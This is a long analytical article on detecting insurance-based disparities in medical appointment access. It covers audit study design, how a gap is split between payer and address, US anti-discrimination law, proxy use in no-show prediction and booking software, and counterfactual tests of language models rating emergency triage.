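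Bohren and colleagues tested the idea with job applications to automotive firms. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. But the earlier discrimination would have left fewer Black applicants with a previous job, and having one raised callbacks by 10 points overall. Bohren and colleagues estimate that this indirect effect accounted for about half of the total discrimination in the second round. The estimate also relies on a survey of hiring managers and counts of local job openings, so it is less direct than the callback rates.

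Medical audits can miss the same kind of earlier obstacle if they give every caller a referral. In Cook County, every caller claimed to have one, but real families have to get it first. In the pooled audits, the Medicaid disadvantage was 1.6-fold for primary care and 3.3-fold for specialists. If a patient needed both appointments and could try only one office at each stage, the ratios would multiply to about 5.3. This figure is only an illustration, because real patients can keep phoning.

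The word "discrimination" needs care here because Bohren and colleagues assume that a person's group stays the same, whereas people move on and off Medicaid. Medicaid patients may also live in poorer ZIP codes mainly because the programme selects people with low incomes. Any gap that arises through their addresses is part of the total gap, but it counts as systemic discrimination only if discriminatory decisions, such as those in housing, caused the difference in addresses. In a study of ethnicity, differences in payer are one way a systemic gap can arise.

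### Splitting a gap of 4.8 days

The invented audit of waits shows how the choice affects the numbers. Privately insured patients waited 10 days with a high-income address and 16 with a low-income one, and Medicaid patients waited 11 and 19. Now suppose that 70% of real Medicaid patients and 30% of real privately insured patients live in the low-income ZIP. Their average waits are

$$0.3 \times 11 + 0.7 \times 19 = 16.6 \qquad\qquad 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 16 = 11.8$$

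and the total gap is 4.8 days. The bundled audit found 9. Researchers sometimes defend bundled profiles as realistic, but this one exaggerates the difference that patients meet, because it puts every Medicaid patient in the low-income ZIP and every private patient in the high-income one. Real groups overlap.

To split the 4.8 days, the team also needs the waits that each group would face with the other group's addresses:

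| | Private patients' addresses (30% low-income) | Medicaid patients' addresses (70% low-income) |
|---|---|---|
| **Private insurance** | 11.8 days | 14.2 days |
| **Medicaid** | 13.4 days | 16.6 days |

Starting from 11.8 days, the team can change the addresses first, which adds 2.4 days, and then the payer, which adds another 2.4, so insurance accounts for half of the gap. If it changes the payer first, the payer adds only 1.6 days and the addresses add 3.2, so insurance accounts for a third. Bohren and colleagues note the same dependence on order in their decomposition, which follows a tradition associated with Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder. They also give a version that averages the two orders, which here assigns 2.0 days to the payer and 2.8 to the address.

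The payer effect varies because Medicaid adds 1 day in the high-income ZIP and 3 in the low-income one. If a share *p* of patients live in the low-income ZIP, it is

$$(1 - p) \times 1 + p \times 3 = 1 + 2p$$

which gives 1.6 at 30%, 2.0 at 50% and 2.4 at 70%. A team that reports "the payer effect" without stating the weights has left out a necessary part of the result.

This problem is familiar from conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles whose traits vary at random. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) cites a paper on it by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, whose subtitle calls the role of "profile distribution" essential. The profile distribution is how often each combination of traits occurs. If a factorial audit uses every combination equally often, its distribution probably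 doesn't match that of any real group of patients.

The choice between 1.6 and 2.4 days depends on the practical question. If offices began to treat Medicaid patients as they now treat privately insured patients with the same address, Medicaid patients would wait 2.4 fewer days on average. If typical privately insured patients switched to Medicaid but kept the same address, they would wait 1.6 days longer. A state that wants to help its current Medicaid patients should use the 2.4-day figure.

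However, the parts don't show how much every remedy would achieve. If offices ignored the address and treated everyone as they now treat patients from the high-income ZIP, the waits would be 11 and 10 days. The gap would shrink by 3.8 days, more than either figure for the address part. That reduction includes the extra 2 days that Medicaid patients face in the low-income ZIP, which ignoring the payer would also remove. Both calculations assume that offices have enough free slots to shorten some patients' waits without lengthening others'.

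Bohren and colleagues' other experiment suggests a way to measure a total gap when the details are too complicated to vary one at a time. They used software to write recommendation letters for fictitious job applicants, and the language differed between applicants with male and female names. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications. The first had male names and the letters written for men, the second had female names and those same letters, and the third had female names and the letters written for women. The first set received wages 21% higher than the third. The difference between the first and second sets was not statistically significant, so the language of the letters accounted for essentially all of the gap.

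An insurance audit could use a privately insured patient with details drawn from real private patients, a Medicaid patient with details drawn from those same patients, and a Medicaid patient with details drawn from real Medicaid patients. In the example, they would wait 11.8, 13.4 and 16.6 days. This design would measure the total gap of 4.8 days and a payer effect of 1.6 days. It would not measure the 2.4-day payer effect, which requires privately insured patients with Medicaid patients' addresses.

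A full factorial audit can produce all of these numbers, and the weighting reduces precision only slightly in this example. With 1,600 independent requests, 400 for each profile, and a standard deviation of 15 days, the main effect has a standard error of 0.75 days. The total gap and both weighted payer effects each have a standard error of about 0.81 days. Weights concentrated on a few profiles would reduce precision more.

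If the audit uses several proxies, the team needs to know how often they occur together. If 70% of Medicaid patients live in low-income ZIP codes and 20% speak Spanish, the share in both groups could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The weights should also describe people who are looking for an appointment, who may differ from enrollees as a whole. If the team can't find good figures, it should publish the average for each profile so that others can apply their own weights.

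### What American law forbids

The choice of gap also matters legally, because US federal civil rights law protects only some of the traits in a patient profile. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is the main ban on discrimination in health care. Its regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), prohibit exclusion on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, or any combination of these, but not on the basis of payer. An office that refuses every Medicaid patient for financial reasons therefore doesn't break this rule by that refusal alone, though state law or the office's contract with a Medicaid plan may still limit what it can refuse.

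The proxies differ in how close they come to a protected trait:

- **Language** is the closest. The regulations define national origin to include the linguistic characteristics of a group, and they require reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access.
- **A name** can suggest race, national origin or sex, so treating patients differently because of what it suggests can be unlawful.
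- **A ZIP code or an area code** is not protected in itself. It matters if an office uses it as a cover for race or national origin.

An audit in which every patient speaks English may thus measure an insurance gap, which federal civil rights law largely permits, and miss a language gap, which it restricts. The hang-ups on Spanish-speaking callers in California raise a question under section 1557 even though every caller had Medicaid. A bundled audit would instead mix such failures with lawful refusals of Medicaid.

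The law also distinguishes intentional discrimination from harmful effects. Courts have often asked whether a person would have been treated the same way if their race had been different and everything else the same. This test resembles a comparison that holds proxies fixed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) questions whether the test, from the employment case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, is the right one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait. If the two are equivalent, an audit could help establish or discredit a claim in court.

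Disparate impact, by contrast, concerns practices that harm one group more, whatever their purpose. Bohren and colleagues say that their total measure matches this idea when researchers compare equally qualified people, which for medical appointments could mean people with the same need for care. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely to have private insurance, so a policy of refusing Medicaid could harm them more even if a receptionist never considered anyone's ethnicity.

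Federal regulators have abandoned that approach under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. On 23 July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a rule that immediately ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) and the Department of Commerce (2026) had already amended theirs. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that HHS issued its rule without notice and comment.

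HHS argues that its old provisions went beyond the statute, which prohibits intentional discrimination, and encouraged decisions based on race. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) criticised the Justice Department's earlier rule for removing a way to challenge treatment delays and reduced access without proving intent. The section 1557 regulations refer to HHS's Title VI rules for their specific prohibitions, so HHS's change probably narrows the section 1557 regulations too.

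Total gaps still have some legal use, because HHS says it will consider statistical disparities along with other evidence of intent. But a total gap between ethnic groups has many possible causes. A gap between names with the payer held fixed is more useful evidence of different treatment, especially where an office says it refused a patient because of her insurance. That gap is still an average across offices, so it isn't enough to prove that a particular office acted unlawfully.

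### Does the federal rule on decision tools cover scheduling?

The section 1557 regulations also prohibit discrimination through patient care decision support tools. Health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

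The rule was still in the federal code on 16 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, but HHS (2026) describes those parts as the provisions on gender identity.

The rule probably doesn't cover ordinary scheduling software, because it defines the tools as ones that support "clinical decision-making". Offering certain slots only to privately insured patients is an administrative decision. A program that uses symptoms to determine how soon a patient needs to be seen is much more likely to count, even if its output is just a date. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a law firm's summary, says that even a paper flowchart for triage can qualify. A no-show predictor is harder to classify because it estimates attendance, which isn't a clinical question,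 but an office might use the estimate to decide how soon to see a sick patient.

Even where the rule applies, the duty to look for risky inputs may not cover proxies such as ZIP code or payer, which are correlated with race but don't measure it.

Scheduling software outside this rule is still subject to the general ban. The regulations cover "all of the operations" of a medical practice that receives federal assistance from HHS, including the front desk and any software that replaces it. If a scheduler treats Spanish speakers worse because of their national origin, the practice can be liable whether the scheduler is a person or a program. But the practice does not have the specific duty to check such software for this problem in advance.

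### A country where the payer is protected

In France, Article L. 1110-3 of the public health code forbids health professionals to refuse to treat people because they have means-tested supplementary coverage or AME (for foreigners without residence permits). The 12-point penalty that Chareyron and colleagues found in 2019 for patients with assistance is therefore evidence of illegal conduct, although a refusal for another reason could still be lawful. In the United States, an equal gap between Medicaid and private insurance could come entirely from offices choosing patients by payer, which federal civil rights law allows.

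## How can a tester tell whether an automated scheduler uses insurance or a proxy for it?

Scheduling software can give Medicaid patients worse slots for three reasons. In direct use, the software reads the payer field, which records who pays for the patient's care. In recovery, it has no payer field but infers much of the same information from other inputs, such as the ZIP code. With a correlated goal, it favours patients for something correlated with the payer, such as being likely to turn up or bringing in more revenue.

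Direct use of the payer field, inference of insurance from other patient details, and a goal of maximising revenue can occur together, since the payer field is useful for maximising revenue. But they need different remedies. Deleting the field ends direct use, though it may only make inference less accurate, and it doesn't change the goal.

### A no-show predictor that included the payer

Epic, which makes electronic health records for hospitals, supplies its customers with a model that predicts no-shows. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) considered using it to decide which appointments to double-book. According to Murray, in *Using the EHR and data science to change how we deliver healthcare*, UCSF was losing about 267,000 appointment slots a year to missed visits, and Epic's model had 22 input variables. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential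 biases to vulnerable patient populations* lists ethnicity, body mass index and financial class among them. Financial class is a billing category that groups patients by payer, so the model had direct access to insurance status.

Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina published the case on the *Health Affairs* blog in January 2020. As quoted by HealthLeaders, they objected that overbooking based on such characteristics could systematically divert care from already marginalised people. If both patients turn up for a double-booked slot, they share time meant for one.

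An input list shows that a model can use the payer, but not how much difference the payer makes. UCSF's data scientists therefore rebuilt the model without the sensitive characteristics. They kept the patient's history of missed visits and features of the appointment, such as the time of day, the weekday and the lead time (the number of days between booking and visit). Murray reports an area under the curve of 0.728 for the rebuilt model and 0.722 for Epic's. This measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who missed a visit than to a randomly chosen patient who came.

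UCSF's model was no less accurate without financial class. Financial class may have added little to its predictions of attendance, or the remaining inputs may have carried much of the same information. In the second case, the rebuilt model could still rank Medicaid patients as higher risks. The two accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right, and the team also reclassified some features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing financial class.

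Murray and colleagues themselves argued that a history of missed visits can bring demographic bias into a model even after the explicit demographic fields are removed. Becker's Hospital Review gives the example of a patient who missed earlier visits because he couldn't take time off work.

Lead time can also be a proxy for insurance. HealthDay's *Model Developed for Predicting Missed Appointments in Primary Care* describes a model built on 1,118,236 appointments, in which lead time was the most important predictor of a missed visit. The Cook County clinics that accepted both callers gave the publicly insured child a date about three weeks later on average. A model that uses lead time would probably rate publicly insured children at these clinics as more likely to miss their visits, partly because of those later dates.

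The larger model's developers detected no bias based on patient characteristics. That is reassuring about its predictions, but a model can be equally accurate for every group and still predict higher average risk for one of them. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the model needs validation beyond the single academic health system that supplied the data.

A vendor that leaves race out of an algorithm's inputs may still include insurance type. NEJM Journal Watch describes one such commercial algorithm, used to find patients at high medical risk.

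### When the goal produces the gap

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied how scheduling programs use no-show predictions. These programs commonly minimise a combined measure of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. The schedule that minimises this measure puts the patients with the highest no-show risk into overbooked slots or right after them, because these patients are the least likely to turn up and cause crowding. When they do come, they tend to wait longer.

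At the large specialty clinic that supplied the data, Black patients had a higher no-show risk than other patients. Samorani and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30% longer. They then changed the goal to minimising the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest. This removed the gap with similar efficiency. The methods that ignored race were not both efficient and fair.

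The study is about race and time spent in the waiting room, whereas most audits measure days until the visit. But the same thing could happen with insurance. Suppose a clinic double-books every patient who has missed two or more visits, and that 40% of its Medicaid patients and 20% of its privately insured patients have missed that many. Changing the payer on a patient's record would not change whether that patient is double-booked, yet Medicaid patients would be twice as likely to get a double-booked slot.

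An outside tester could easily miss this gap because a patient who books a slot learns the date and time but usually not whether someone else has the same slot. Fictitious new patients also have no history of missed visits, so the most important input is blank in every test.

The same no-show score can help or harm patients, depending on how the office uses it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, used a model to identify patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%, then phoned a random selection of them to offer help such as transport or a telehealth visit. Among Black patients, those who got a call missed 36% fewer visits than those who did not. Race and ethnicity were not inputs to the model.

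UCSF also decided to use its rebuilt model only for help such as reminders and rides. Its no-show rate fell by an average of 9% in 12 clinics compared with the year before. That comparison is weaker evidence than MetroHealth's random selection. Fox, in *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months*, describes a similar use of another vendor's predictor at a community health centre in New York. A tester who finds that the payer affects a risk score should therefore check what the score triggers before calling the effect a disadvantage.

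### What deployed booking agents take in

Patients don't usually interact with a no-show predictor, but the newest schedulers talk to them. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon Connect Health can now manage inbound calls on its own, and that a patient can complete several tasks in one conversation. Catholic Health, a system on Long Island, has introduced voice agents for patient access lines that receive about 600,000 calls a year. *Eliminating patient hold times* (Becker's Hospital Review) says the early uses were identity checks, triage and routing.

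The clearest public account of a scheduler's inputs comes from a vendor, ReferralMD (2026), which says its voice agent verifies the patient's identity, asks for the reason for the visit, and offers times according to rules that each customer defines. These rules can include appointment type, location, specialty and "insurance requirement". An insurance rule can make the outcome depend on the payer even if the agent handles the conversation neutrally. Two clinics with the same agent may treat Medicaid patients differently, so results from one clinic are weak evidence about the product as a whole.

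Other agents openly ask for details that can act as proxies for insurance. One at Community Health Network's urgent care centres steps in when a patient abandons an online booking. According to TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, it asks how far the patient will drive and which day or time suits them, then ranks the options. A patient without a car may name a short distance and get fewer choices. That could produce a payer gap even if the agent did what the patient asked.

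Some products also serve goals that could be correlated with the payer. Assort Health (2026) advertises an agent that phones patients to keep schedules full, bring "lapsed revenue" back into the practice and collect unpaid balances. Pursuing these goals would favour privately insured patients if the practice or the software chose whom to call first by how much money each visit was likely to bring in.

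A tester can learn from vendors' descriptions what kinds of information a scheduler may receive, but has to run an experiment to find out how much each kind changes the date a patient gets.

### Testing from outside

A tester can start by listing everything that reaches the scheduler. This includes form fields and answers to an agent's questions, as well as details that nobody states, such as the caller's number, the language the software detects, the time of the request and any earlier record of the patient. A few trial bookings will show the order of the questions. If the agent asks for insurance only after offering a date, the patient's insurance can't have affected that offer unless the software already had it from a record.

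The tester next sends pairs of profiles that match in everything except randomly assigned names and phone numbers. The two requests should be as far apart in time as those in the later test pairs. A fixed booking rule will give both the same answer if the calendar hasn't changed. A conversational agent may give different answers, because its wording can vary between runs and a misheard word can change the course of the conversation.

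Pairs of identical requests measure the noise, and they can also help reveal an effect that cancels out in the average. Suppose a tester sends one such pair to each of 200 clinics that use the same software, and 12 pairs (6%) get different answers. The tester then sends 200 pairs that differ in the payer, and 40 (20%) get different answers, 20 favouring each payer. The average gap is zero, but the payer pairs disagree far more often than noise would explain. Some clinics may have reserved slots for Medicaid patients while others have closed their calendars to them.

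The next step is to change the payer while keeping the proxies fixed, and to confirm that the software registered the change. Speech recognition could plausibly transcribe "Medicaid" as "Medicare". A tester can ask the agent to repeat the insurance or check the confirmation message. Without this check, finding no difference might only mean that both patients had the same payer on file.

After that, the tester keeps the payer fixed and changes the ZIP code, name, language, phone number and any other proxies one at a time. The tester does this once with Medicaid and once with private insurance, because a proxy may matter for only one of them.

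Changing one detail at a time can still miss an effect, so the last comparison crosses the payer with the proxies in a factorial design. Datta, Sen and Zick give an example in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. A classifier approves people only if they are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing age or income alone doesn't alter the decision, but changing both does.

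If a scheduler double-books only Medicaid patients who live far away, a tester who starts with a privately insured patient living nearby and changes only the payer or only the address will find no effect. This also happens with trained models. When Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict income from census data, they found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence on the result.

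The test also needs a positive control, a change that should affect the date offered. Urgency is a good choice for medical appointments. A tester might tell an orthopaedic scheduler that one patient's knee has ached for months and that another's gave way yesterday and won't bear weight. If both get the same date, the software may ignore symptoms, or the calendar may be so empty that every patient can be seen the next day, in which case insurance couldn't change the date either.

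The control should be no stronger than necessary. If the test is meant to detect a difference of a few days between payers, moderately urgent symptoms make a more informative control than chest pain. The scheduler will probably respond very differently to a patient with chest pain than to one who wants a check-up, so finding that difference shows only that the test can detect very large effects.

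The table gives the main conclusions. In every row, "changes the answer" means by more than identical profiles differ.

| What changes the answer | What the tester can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer, with the proxies fixed** | Something in the booking process uses the payer | Whether it is the agent, a clinic rule or an insurance check, and what goal it serves |
| **A proxy, with the payer fixed, but not the payer** | The process uses the proxy, and direct use of the payer is at most small | Whether the proxy stands in for the payer or matters for another reason |
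| **Payer and a proxy, each on its own** | The process uses both | How much of the real gap each explains, which depends on how common each profile is |
| **Payer and a proxy, only in combination** | The process uses both, and single changes from some starting profiles will miss it | Whether untested combinations matter too |
| **Payer, in opposite directions at different clinics** | The process uses the payer, although the average gap is near zero | Which clinics favour which payer, and why |
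| **Urgency only** | No effect found for the payer or the tested proxies | Effects too small to detect, effects of patient history, and hidden treatment such as double-booking |
| **Nothing, including urgency** | The test is uninformative | Everything, until the tester finds out why the control failed |

A finding of no effect should always come with an upper limit on how often the payer could still matter. If 300 independent payer pairs all get matching answers, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar requests in which the payer matters is about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs). Repeating one request 300 times at one clinic doesn't establish that limit for other clinics or patients. With software that gives consistent answers, varying the profiles is usually more useful than repeating them.

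### Why removing the payer field does not settle the matter

An outside test can show that ZIP code has an effect, but not why. A tester who can run the model on patient records, or retrain it, can learn more.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, half with Medicaid and half with private insurance. Medicaid patients miss 20% of their visits and privately insured patients miss 10%, wherever they live. As in the invented audit of waits, 70% of the Medicaid patients and 30% of the privately insured patients live in a low-income ZIP code. The clinic double-books every patient whose predicted risk of missing a visit is above 15%. If the model includes the payer, the clinic double-books every Medicaid patient and no privately insured patients.

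Now the clinic deletes the payer field and retrains the model. The low-income ZIP has 350 Medicaid patients and 150 privately insured ones, so its average risk is

$$\frac{350 \times 20\% + 150 \times 10\%}{500} = 17\%$$

and by the same calculation the risk in the high-income ZIP is 13%. The model will predict 17% for everyone in one and 13% for everyone in the other, although the address itself has no effect on attendance. The clinic then double-books 70% of its Medicaid patients and 30% of its privately insured patients.

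Deleting the field reduced the double-booking gap from 100 points to 40. It also harmed a new group, the 150 privately insured patients in the low-income ZIP, who attend as reliably as other privately insured patients but now get double-booked. The average predicted risks for the two payer groups differ by only 1.6 points (15.8% and 14.2%), so a tester who compared scores instead of bookings would badly underestimate the gap.

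### Can the other inputs predict the payer?

A tester can check whether the remaining inputs reveal the payer by training a second model to guess it from them. In the example, guessing "Medicaid" for everybody in the low-income ZIP and "private" for everybody else would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Combining several weak proxies can do better. If three details each split 70/30 in the same way and are unrelated to one another within each payer, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time overall, and 93% of the time when all three point to the same payer.

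If a tester can guess a patient's insurance from other details, the information is available to the scheduler, but the scheduler may not use it. For example, a model could receive the ZIP code and give it no weight. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore defines proxy use as occurring when some calculation inside the program is associated with the protected trait and also influences the output.

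To measure the influence, a program computes that inner result for pairs of people drawn at random, replaces the first person's result with the second's, and records how often the final decision changes. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses the same measures in a repair procedure. It searches the program for proxies above chosen thresholds, an outside judge decides whether each use is acceptable, and the procedure alters those the judge rejects. In a no-show model, the inner calculation might be a subtotal of ZIP code, area code and lead time that tracks Medicaid closely, even if none of the three does so alone. A tester needs access to the program's code to find it.

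Friedler (2023) describes a related pair of tests. An audit for direct influence replaces one input with random noise and measures how much worse the model performs. An audit for indirect influence also removes the information about that input from the other inputs. In the clinic without a payer field, the direct test would find no influence from the payer. The indirect test would remove what the ZIP code reveals about the payer, so the model would predict 15% for every patient and could no longer rank them.

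Retraining the model with the payer included can also help separate recovery from a correlated goal. In this example, the 4-point difference between ZIP codes disappears, because the address mattered only as a stand-in for the payer. If people in the low-income ZIP instead missed more visits because of a long bus journey, the difference would remain, and the clinic might do better to offer rides than to change the model's inputs. The check works only to the extent that the model includes other factors related to both payer and ZIP. A clinic also cannot run it after deleting the payer from its test data.

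### Measuring the influence of an input

Datta and colleagues developed a more general method, quantitative input influence. It compares a result on real records with the same result after one input has been randomised:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

*Q* is the quantity of interest, such as the share of Medicaid patients that a clinic double-books. *X* stands for the real records. In the second term, the tester replaces input *i* with values drawn at random from that input's overall distribution and leaves the other inputs unchanged, which breaks the correlation between input *i* and the others.

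In the clinic without a payer field, the scheduler double-books 70% of Medicaid patients. Shuffling the payer doesn't change this rate, so the payer's influence is zero. Shuffling the ZIP codes puts half of each payer group in the low-income ZIP and lowers the rate to 50%, so the ZIP code's influence is 20 points. The tester can also measure the gap between payers. Shuffling the ZIP codes reduces that gap from 40 points to zero, which shows that the ZIP code produces it.

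Datta and colleagues illustrate the same reasoning with a moving company that hires people based on how much they can lift. Lifting ability is correlated with gender, so women get fewer jobs. Randomising gender doesn't change women's chances of being hired, but randomising lifting ability does. The company may have a legitimate business reason for testing lifting ability, so it matters which input the software uses. The method identifies that input, but people still have to judge whether using it is fair.

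They also trained classifiers with and without gender as an input. For a decision tree that predicted income, removing gender cut its influence from 0.023 to zero but barely changed the correlation between gender and the result, which was 0.213 with gender included and 0.215 without it. An analyst wouldn't have noticed from the correlation alone that gender was gone, and might have concluded from the influence alone that the classifier treated men and women alike.

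In another experiment, Datta and colleagues planted a bias to see whether the method would detect it. They assigned people random ZIP codes and made the classifier reject everyone in a protected group who lived in certain ZIP codes. As they increased the share of such ZIP codes, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. This check is like the positive control in an outside test, and anyone with a copy of a scheduler could repeat it by planting a rule against Medicaid.

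The tester can randomise several inputs together to detect effects that appear only in combination. The extra runs take little time. Datta and colleagues calculated that about 37,000 samples are enough to put an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with at least 95% confidence. Most of their classifiers could process that many in about a second, which is far beyond what a telephone audit could do.

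The method requires full control of the inputs, a view of every output and a dataset of realistic patients, but not access to the program's code. A vendor or hospital can meet these requirements, but a caller can't. Randomising also creates implausible patients, as a full factorial design does. A record with private insurance and an income below the poverty line may be unlike anything in the training data, so a model's response to it may not mean much.

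### Requests that software treats differently from a person

Automation removes some of the problems of a telephone audit, such as a receptionist becoming suspicious of a familiar voice, but it creates others. There is little published evidence on how often these new problems occur in tests of booking software, so the following precautions are based mainly on how the systems work.

An invented member number is a bigger problem with software than with a receptionist, who may accept that the patient left the card at home. Software can query the insurer within seconds and find no such member. It may then end the booking, transfer the call or treat the patient as uninsured. If it checks Medicaid numbers immediately and private ones later, the failed checks will look like worse treatment of Medicaid patients. Using a real person's number is not acceptable. If the operator cooperates, the tester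 can use test members that pass the check for both payers. Otherwise, the tester should compare only what happens before the check and report failed checks separately.

Identity checks raise a similar difficulty, because an agent may handle unknown callers differently from existing patients. A test with invented new patients shows only how the agent handles new patients.

Reusing a phone number is also riskier with software, which may attach the second request to the first patient's record without confirmation and carry over the old insurance and preferred language. Each profile needs its own phone number, date of birth and email address, and a tester who books through a website should clear the browser's stored data. Repeating the first profile under a new identity at the end of the test can show whether the software has begun to treat the tester's requests differently.

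Test bookings also use up slots. If the next free times are Monday and Thursday, the first profile takes Monday and the second gets Thursday, whatever their insurance. Randomising the order removes the bias, but a real patient still loses the Monday slot. It is better to record the offered time and stop before confirming. Where the software shows a date only after booking, the tester should cancel immediately and check that the slot has reappeared before sending the second request. Some products, including Assort Health's, automatically fill cancelled appointments, so the slot may not reappear. The cancellation may also stay on the invented patient's record and raise their predicted no-show risk.

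A vendor can update a model, or a clinic can edit its rules, in the middle of a test. If the tester changes the payer in March and the ZIP code in April, the tester could mistake the effect of an update between the two for a difference between the effects of payer and ZIP code. Mixing all the profiles every day prevents this, as does sending both requests in a pair within minutes of each other. Repeating one unchanged reference profile daily will often reveal an unannounced update. The report should give dates and version numbers, because the results may not apply to the next version. Murray noted that Epic had improved its own overbooking model since the UCSF work.

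The tester may also be a program. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the booking company Zocdoc has opened its service to AI agents. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) cites Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer as saying that health systems have to decide whether to block patients' agents or build their own. A block on all automated requests would make them fail equally often for both payers, hiding any difference in how the scheduler treats them. A tester who automates the requests should make some of them by hand to check whether the results agree.

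A sandbox, which is a separate copy of the software for testing, avoids most of these problems. No real patient loses a slot, and the tester can restore the same calendar before each request, which is impossible in a live clinic. But a sandbox may have default rules, no insurance checks and a calendar with many open slots. If the live scheduler favours private patients only when slots are scarce, the sandbox will show no gap. The sandbox should therefore have the clinic's own rules and a recent snapshot of its calendar, and the urgency control should work in it. The tester can then send a few live requests to check whether the two versions agree.

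## What have tests of language models shown when the patient's insurance is stated?

A large language model, the text-generating program inside most conversational agents, is easier to test than a live booking system. A researcher can add a phrase about insurance to a patient description and see whether the answer changes, without using up a clinic's appointment slot. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 generally asked about urgency, diagnosis or treatment, so their results are only indirect evidence about appointments.

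### One phrase at a time

The most detailed figures on insurance come from a test of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Each model read the notes on 352 children at an emergency department and rated each child from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) on the Emergency Severity Index.

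Aljohani and colleagues first had the models rate every child from the clinical notes alone. They then added one phrase, for example that the child had commercial coverage or was uninsured, and asked for a new rating. They used 39 phrases about traits such as language, housing and neighbourhood income, but never added two at once. Every prompt instructed the models to judge only the clinical facts and listed insurance among the details to disregard, so a model that changed its rating because of an insurance phrase had failed to follow the instruction. The test can't show whether the instruction helped, because no prompt omitted it.

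The team ran the same prompts five times to check that the ratings were stable. Seven models gave each child the same rating in all five runs, and two others did so for about 98% and 99% of the children. The tenth did so for only 3.7%, and the team excluded it because random variation could have been mistaken for an effect of insurance.

The team also ran positive controls on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One was the base model, and the other was a version they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on triage cases. Adding that the child was having a seizure raised the urgency for 86% of children with the base model and 100% with the fine-tuned one. That shows the models didn't ignore added text. A weaker and more informative control, saying that the child would probably need tests, fluids and medication, raised the urgency for 36% and 39%. (This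 detail should matter mainly for children with ratings of 4 or 5.)

### What a silent baseline hides

Aljohani and colleagues compared each phrase with a silent baseline, a prompt that mentions no insurance at all. These are their results for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of the 352 children:

| | Rating changed | To lower urgency | To higher urgency | Lower minus higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
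| **Base model, commercial coverage** | 19.89 | 18.47 | 1.42 | 17.05 |
| **Base model, uninsured** | 19.60 | 14.49 | 5.11 | 9.38 |
| **Fine-tuned model, commercial coverage** | 8.52 | 7.67 | 0.85 | 6.82 |
| **Fine-tuned model, uninsured** | 5.68 | 3.98 | 1.70 | 2.28 |

In the base model, the two phrases changed almost the same share of ratings (first column), but "commercial coverage" moved them towards lower urgency more consistently than "uninsured" did (last column). This suggests that the model does not treat the two kinds of patient alike. The difference between the phrases in the last column is 7.7 percentage points in the base model and 4.5 in the fine-tuned one. The last column comes from subtracting the published rates. Aljohani and colleagues do not report it, and it has not been tested for significance.

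The published rates also don't show how often the same child got a different rating with each kind of insurance. In the base model, "commercial coverage" changed the ratings of 70 of the 352 children, and "uninsured" changed 69. The ratings under the two phrases could have differed for anywhere from 14 children (4%), if the two groups overlapped as much as possible, to 139 (39%), if they didn't overlap at all. Comparing each child's two ratings would settle this without new data.

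Another weakness of a silent baseline is that almost any added phrase may change the answer. Telling the base model that the child spoke English changed 19.0% of its ratings, with a net shift of 9.4 points towards lower urgency, the same net shift as for "uninsured". The effect of "uninsured" may therefore have little to do with insurance, although a statement about language is only a rough substitute for a meaningless one. Comparing the two payers directly removes any effect that both phrases share.

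Repeating identical prompts doesn't detect this kind of sensitivity. One larger model, MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, gave the same ratings in all five runs but kept its original rating only 29% of the time when the team added a phrase about insurance, income or housing. A test should therefore include a few irrelevant phrases as well as exact repeats.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on 220 emergency visits, using 32 pairs of favourable and unfavourable phrases. The model rated each case with the favourable phrase, with the unfavourable phrase and with neither. For some traits, both the favourable and the unfavourable phrase moved the ratings in the same direction. A researcher who had compared only one phrase with the version containing neither would have attributed the change to that phrase.

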